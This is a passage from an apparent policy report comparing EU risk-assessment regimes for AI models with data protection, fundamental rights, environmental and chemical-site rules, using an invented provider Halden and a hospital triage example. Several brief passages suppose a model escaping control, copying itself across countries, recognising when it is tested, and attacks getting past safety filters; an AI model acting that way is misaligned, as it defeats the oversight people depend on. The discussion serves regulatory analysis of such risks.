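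A company with €30 billion in turnover can be fined up to €1.8 billion under the DSA, twice the maximum under the AI Act. The DSA also allows daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, for which the AI Act has no usable equivalent. However, the DSA caps fines for misleading answers at 1 percent of turnover, while the AI Act sets no lower maximum for them.

### When a covered model runs inside a covered platform

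Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, models built into a designated platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's risk rules. The "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act are then presumed to be fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

This could save a company from assessing the same danger twice, but its effect is limited. A recital cannot by itself remove a duty in Article 55. The presumption also concerns the model as part of the platform, so it would not obviously extend to other companies that use the same model through an API. Risks such as a model escaping its developer's control also fit poorly into a law about online services.

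The presumption in recital 118 should depend on what the platform has assessed. If X's reports never mentioned Grok, for example, they cannot reasonably count as an assessment of the model behind it. The AI Office should ask any company that relies on the presumption to identify the pages of its DSA report that cover each risk.

ChatGPT became the first chatbot to fall under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 31 August 2026). The European Commission classified it as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

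Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, so it is unclear how much of the product its DSA designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess. They add that even a narrower assessment should examine how the model selects and ranks information. Their broader reading makes sense for users, who may not notice whether an answer came from a search or from the model alone.

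Researchers will also gain a right to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. OpenAI's published assessment could help fill the gap on manipulation in its GPT-6.2 system card, because the DSA covers risks to elections.

The period for ChatGPT's first audit starts four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish the report. If the notification came on the day of designation, OpenAI could publish its first assessment as late as March 2028. The audit rules already mention applications built on large language models. They advise auditors to examine the company's controls before choosing tests, and to combine several methods if the controls are weak.

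### Lessons for AI audits

The strongest lesson from the DSA is that audits cannot make up for vague duties. Auditors gave clear answers about stored documents and late notices, but when they had to judge whether a risk assessment was good enough, they mostly checked paperwork. AI auditors would probably be just as reluctant to question Halden's 5 percent limit for successful attacks.

AI audit laws should also state what auditors must do during an official investigation. Otherwise, auditors might decline to judge OpenAI's risk assessment because the Commission was examining it. A reasonable compromise would let auditors leave the legal conclusion to the regulator but require them to carry out the usual tests and report their findings.

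Publication has proved useful because it let outsiders discover the missing assessment of Grok, the contract that ruled out legal interpretation and the gaps in Facebook's audit. AI companies have more information that attackers could misuse than platforms do, so their reports need more redactions, but these should rarely cover an auditor's contract, methods or list of unanswered questions.

Only two of the 19 services in both audit rounds, X and AliExpress, changed auditors, so the evidence does not show that companies routinely dismiss critical auditors. X's case justifies requiring companies to explain a change of auditor publicly. It is not enough to show that regulators must appoint every auditor, although doing so would remove auditors' incentive to please a client.

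It also does not show that accounting firms cannot do good audits. FTI was more critical than the large accounting firms, but Holznagel notes that X may also have complied less than other platforms. A better comparison would have two firms audit the same company independently, with the same access and in the same year.

Results from platforms may also be a poor guide to how well auditors can judge catastrophic risks. The Commission could buy chargers on Temu and count how many were unsafe. An AI auditor could not count the catastrophes caused by a new model this way, and would depend more on laboratory tests and the expertise of the people who run them. But an auditor with access to the model could repeat those tests, whereas the DSA's auditors often did little testing even of systems already in use.

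The Commission opened a review of the DSA on 4 December 2026 and gave the public six weeks to comment. It could use the review to decide whether auditors may skip assessing duties that are under investigation, ideally before ChatGPT's first audit is due.

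## Comparison with data protection, fundamental rights, environmental and industrial safety assessments

The EU's rules on environmental impact assessment date back to a 1985 directive, long before EU law covered online platforms or AI models. An authority examines the plans for a motorway or a large chemical plant before work starts. By contrast, an organisation that handles personal data or uses high-risk AI normally decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, much as an AI provider does.

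### Data protection impact assessments

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires an impact assessment when a planned use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Examples include large-scale use of health records and systematic monitoring of public places. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must write the assessment before that use begins.

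The controller describes the planned use, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out safeguards. If it has a data protection officer, it asks for their advice, and where appropriate it seeks the views of the people affected. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft common form from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, also has fields for secondary uses of the data and for outside companies that handle it. National authorities will either adopt the form as their only standard or align their own forms with it, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).

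Nobody routinely checks the result of a data protection impact assessment. *Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016) requires the controller to consult the data protection authority only if the assessment indicates a high risk, which in practice means a risk that stays high despite the planned safeguards. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in a complex case, and it can ban the planned use.

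This gives controllers a reason to score risks low. A controller that rates a remaining risk as high may have to wait 14 weeks, but one that rates the same risk as medium can start at once. According to *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35. Such fines can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the GDPR does not require controllers to publish their assessments, so outsiders may never see the scores unless an authority investigates.

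Some of these rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on their position on simplifying data protection law.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require a similar assessment from some deployers (organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work). As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* sets out, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

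The deployer writes the assessment before it first uses the system. It describes how and how often it will use the system, which people this could affect, what harm they could suffer and how staff will oversee the system. It also explains what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The second paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, allows a deployer in similar cases to rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider.

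The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on AI products, but does not have to wait for a reply. Deployers that are public authorities also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of other deployer duties but not of Article 27, so the penalty for a poor assessment will depend mainly on national law.

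Deployers will have to use a standard form for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office invites comments on a draft until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try it on one of their own systems (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 16 November 2026). The trial is worthwhile because the final form will become an online tool, and deployers could easily complete a simple form without thinking.

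*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for the active participation of the people affected. Participation is useful because a welfare office, for example, may not realise that many of its applicants share a phone or cannot read a long explanation. Deployers who want to go beyond the form can find some guidance in Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which advises EU-funded researchers and includes participation in its assessment method.

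### Environmental impact assessments

*Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), amended in 2014, gives the public a much larger role. Some projects always need an assessment, including nuclear power stations, airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres and thermal power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts. For others, such as wind farms and shopping centres, each country sets thresholds or decides case by case. The authority normally has 90 days to decide, and it publishes its reasons even when it finds that no assessment is needed.

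The company or public body behind the project has competent experts prepare the report. Besides the likely effects and the measures to reduce them, the report must cover:

- the reasonable alternatives that the developer studied, and the reasons for its choice;
- the project's combined effects with other existing or approved projects;
- the forecasting methods, the difficulties the developer met and the main uncertainties;
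- a non-technical summary.

The idea of combined effects is useful for AI. The invented company Halden accepts at most one large cyber disruption from its model H1 every 20 years. If ten companies each released a model that only just met the same limit, Europe could expect one such disruption every two years, but no single Model Report would show this.

The public has at least 30 days to comment on the report, while the authority can still choose any option. The authority then reaches its own reasoned conclusion. If it approves the project, it attaches any environmental conditions and arranges monitoring where appropriate. If it refuses, it gives its main reasons. People with a sufficient interest, including environmental groups, can challenge the decision in court.

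Under the directive, the authority must take the findings into account, but it can still approve a harmful project, such as a motorway through a forest, if it explains why. If Halden built a 300-megawatt gas power station for its data centre, the neighbours could read the assessment and object before the authority decided, but they have no such rights over the model that Halden trains there.

### Safety reports for sites with dangerous substances

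*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances. For the most toxic substances, a site falls under the directive at five tonnes. At 20 tonnes it becomes an "upper-tier" site, and its operator must write a safety report.

The operator must show in the report that it has identified possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them and limit the damage. It must also show that it has an internal emergency plan and that the site's design is safe and reliable enough. The operator also names the organisations that helped to write the report.

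Before construction or operation begins, the authority examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions. It must ban the use of a site if the safety measures are seriously deficient, and it may do so if the operator has not submitted the report on time. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on the hazards. The operator reviews the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new knowledge justifies it.

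Anyone can ask to see the report. The operator can ask to keep parts secret, for example because they would help a saboteur, but the authority decides. This is better than the arrangement for AI models, where the company itself chooses what to leave out of the public summary.

### The five regimes compared

| | Data protection | Fundamental rights | Environment | Industrial safety | Systemic risk (AI Act and Code) |
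|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | First use of a high-risk AI system by certain deployers | A listed project, or another that the authority selects | Dangerous substances above a set quantity | A model with the most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who writes it | The controller | The deployer | The developer of the project | The operator of the site | The provider of the model |
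| Main contents | Purpose, necessity, risks, safeguards | People affected, harms, human oversight, complaints | Effects, alternatives, safeguards, uncertainties | Accident scenarios, prevention, emergency plans | Test results, risk estimates, safeguards, reasons for release |
| Who checks it | The data protection authority, if high risk remains or it investigates | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results | The authority that approves projects, after public comments | The authority, which also inspects the site | The AI Office, which need not approve the release |
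| What the public sees | Nothing, unless the controller publishes it | A summary, if the deployer is a public authority | The report and the decision, without confidential parts | The report on request, without confidential parts | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What can follow from a bad one | Advice, a ban or a fine | Mainly a matter for national law | Requests for more information, refusal or a court case | A ban on using the site | An order to reduce the risk, withdrawal or a fine |

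The AI Office can leave a Model Report unanswered, but environmental and industrial safety authorities must reach a conclusion on every report, so their silence does not count as approval. Reaching these conclusions takes many more staff, which is easier to arrange when national and local authorities share the work.

### A hospital that builds on H1

Suppose that a public hospital wants to use H1 to sort emergency patients by urgency. It builds the service itself and plans to start on 3 April 2028. Four assessments or sets of documents are then relevant:

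- Halden owes the systemic-risk assessment of H1, which it completed before releasing the model in June 2027. It does not repeat the work for each customer.
- The hospital owes technical documentation and a risk-management process for the triage service. Emergency triage is a high-risk use, and the hospital counts as the system's provider because it builds the service and runs it under its own name.
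- As a public body that uses the service, the hospital also owes a fundamental rights impact assessment.
- As the controller of large numbers of health records, it owes a data protection impact assessment.

The software needs no environmental assessment or industrial safety report, but it may count as a medical device, and medical devices have their own safety rules. The hospital can avoid describing the project twice by using DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form that combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments.

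Halden must give companies and public bodies that build on H1 enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, but that information answers only some of the hospital's questions.

| What the hospital needs to know | Whether Halden's documents help |
|---|---|
| Whether H1 accepts the hospital's data formats, and whether Halden allows medical use | Yes. Halden must provide this information |
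| Whether Halden trained H1 on patient records | Partly. The public summary of the training data describes it only in general terms |
| Whether a safeguard failed in testing | Only if Halden publishes it, because the full Model Report is confidential |
| Whether Halden keeps what staff type into the service, and for how long | Mainly through the contract |
| How often the service misses an urgent case | No. The hospital has to test this |
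| Whether it misses more urgent cases in some groups of patients | No. The hospital has to test this too |

Even the full Model Report would not answer the last two questions, because it concerns large-scale harms such as cyberattacks. H1 could pass all of Halden's tests and still be bad at triage.

The hospital therefore runs the service alongside its nurses, who keep making the decisions. Of 200 patients with urgent conditions, the service misses six, or 3 percent. But four of the six are among the 40 patients who do not speak the local language well. The service misses 10 percent of this group and 1.25 percent of the others. If language made no difference, the chance of at least four of the six misses falling in this group would be about 1.5 percent.

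An assessment based on the 3 percent average would have hidden the problem. The hospital decides that nurses will continue to assess patients in the same group as these 40 without using the service until a new trial gives better results. It records this decision in its fundamental rights assessment as a human oversight measure.

Halden has to monitor H1 for misuse after release and may want to keep conversation logs to do so, but the hospital must limit how much patient data leaves its control. If the hospital cannot resolve this with Halden and still sees a high risk to privacy, it must consult the data protection authority. It would need to submit its request by 7 February 2028 to have an answer by 3 April, and a complex case could take until 15 May.

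A hospital has little leverage in such talks because it is one small customer among many. Providers of covered models should have to give customers with high-risk uses a confidential extract of the Model Report, listing which safeguards failed and under what conditions. The extract would help the hospital decide what to test in its own trial, which would still be necessary.

### Whether assessments change decisions

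Official figures can show the burden of an assessment system, but they are a poor guide to whether the assessments changed anything. Under the environmental directive, member states report every six years, where they have the data, on how many projects were assessed, how long assessments took on average and roughly what they cost. They do not have to report how many projects authorities refused or how many developers changed their plans because of the findings.

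Counting refusals would not be enough either. A developer who expects trouble may move a road away from a wetland before applying, and this success would appear in the statistics as an ordinary approval. A better study would compare the first design with the approved one and find out what prompted each change.

The European Commission has better data on industrial accidents. Its *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) covers more than 11,000 sites and counts an average of fewer than 22 major accidents a year from 2019 to 2022, or about one a year for every 500 sites. The Commission found that accidents had also become less damaging, and concluded that sites across Europe operate more safely.

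This evidence is encouraging but does not show what the safety reports contributed, because it does not compare covered sites with similar sites outside the rules. The fall in damage could also come from better equipment, inspections or changes in production. Chance alone could move a four-year total of about 88 accidents by about 20 percent in either direction. A further summary by the European Commission is meant to establish how well member states apply the directive and where they fall short, not whether the reports prevent accidents.

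The directive's recitals are less clear than the Commission's conclusion. The European Parliament and Council wrote in 2012 that the previous directive had made accidents less likely, but also that a review had found a stable accident rate. Both can be true if accidents would otherwise have increased, but a stable rate cannot prove that they would have.

The Commission's list of remaining problems is more useful for AI policy. The problems are with inspections, tests of external emergency plans and information for the public. All of these depend heavily on public authorities, so the work that follows a safety report is still a weak point, even after decades of such reports. The AI Office, with its small evaluation unit, will probably have the same problem.

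In data protection, the Barcelona case that Rijo describes shows that an authority can check whether reassuring scores are justified, but not how many such scores go unexamined. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland, and called for oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support. The interviews ended before Article 27 applied to anyone, so they can help explain how organisations think about these risks but cannot show whether the new duty will change what they do. The FRA director's statement that such assessments are "good for business" is also still a prediction where Article 27 is concerned.

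The AI Office could collect better evidence with little extra work, because Frameworks, Model Reports and changelogs record what a company planned and what it eventually did. It could publish each year the number of assessments that led a company to delay, restrict or change a model, without naming anyone. If that number stayed at zero for several years, the assessments would probably have become a formality.

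### How far the comparison with chemical plants holds

Industrial safety is the most appealing model for AI because both fields deal with rare disasters and the operator has to show that it has prevented them. AI developers have begun to write safety cases that follow the same logic. Several other industrial practices would also transfer well.

Inspectors visit chemical sites whether or not a report has arrived, so a plant cannot avoid scrutiny by filing late. The AI Office oversees few enough providers of covered models that it could visit each one every year. Chemical site inspectors also investigate serious near misses as soon as possible, whereas the Code does not require an incident report for a near miss alone.

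Emergency planning may be the most neglected of these practices in AI. A chemical plant has an internal emergency plan, and local authorities normally have another for the surrounding area. Both plans must be tested at least every three years. The four duties in Article 55 include nothing comparable for public authorities. If a model copied itself to computers in several countries, officials might have to work out during the incident who could shut those computers down.

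Industrial safety measurements transfer much less well to AI models. An inspector can weigh 20 tonnes of a toxic substance whose toxicity stays the same, but H1's cyber score could rise after release as users write better prompts and build better tools. Planners can also keep houses at a distance from a plant because it stays where it is, but distance offers no protection against a stolen copy of H1.

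Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of separate barriers. Suppose Halden adds a second filter to H1 and each filter lets through 5 percent of attacks. If the filters failed independently, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of attacks would pass both. But attackers search for a method that works and then reuse it. If half of the attacks that beat the first filter also beat the second, 2.5 percent get through, ten times as many. Industrial plants have shared failures too, such as a flood that disables two pumps at once, but such accidents do not involve anyone searching for weaknesses.

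Industrial plants also have no real equivalent of a model that recognises when it is being tested. Staff may be more careful during an inspection, but the tanks and valves, where much of the danger lies, behave as usual.

Regulators will not have useful accident statistics for AI models soon. If 15 AI providers had major accidents at the same rate as Seveso sites, one a year for every 500 sites, the first would be expected only after about 33 years. Nobody knows whether the true rate is similar, and one accident could be far worse than any at a chemical plant. Regulators will therefore have to learn from near misses and laboratory tests in the meantime.

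An authority that cannot measure an AI model's risks well may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. This is a good reason not to require a licence for every model. It is a weaker reason to keep the authority from seeing the evidence before release, because a company that decides alone faces the same uncertainty and also has an interest in releasing the model.

The GDPR offers a compromise that stops short of licensing. A company whose model reaches a new risk tier could be required to consult the AI Office, which would have eight weeks to comment before release. A measured tier would be harder for a company to avoid than a "high" risk rating in a data protection assessment, especially if the AI Office published reference points for the tier. H1 reached its cyber tier in early March 2027. If Halden had consulted the AI Office on 8 March, the eight weeks would have ended on 3 May,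 four weeks before the planned release. Officials could have asked about the April attacks while Halden was still improving the filter.
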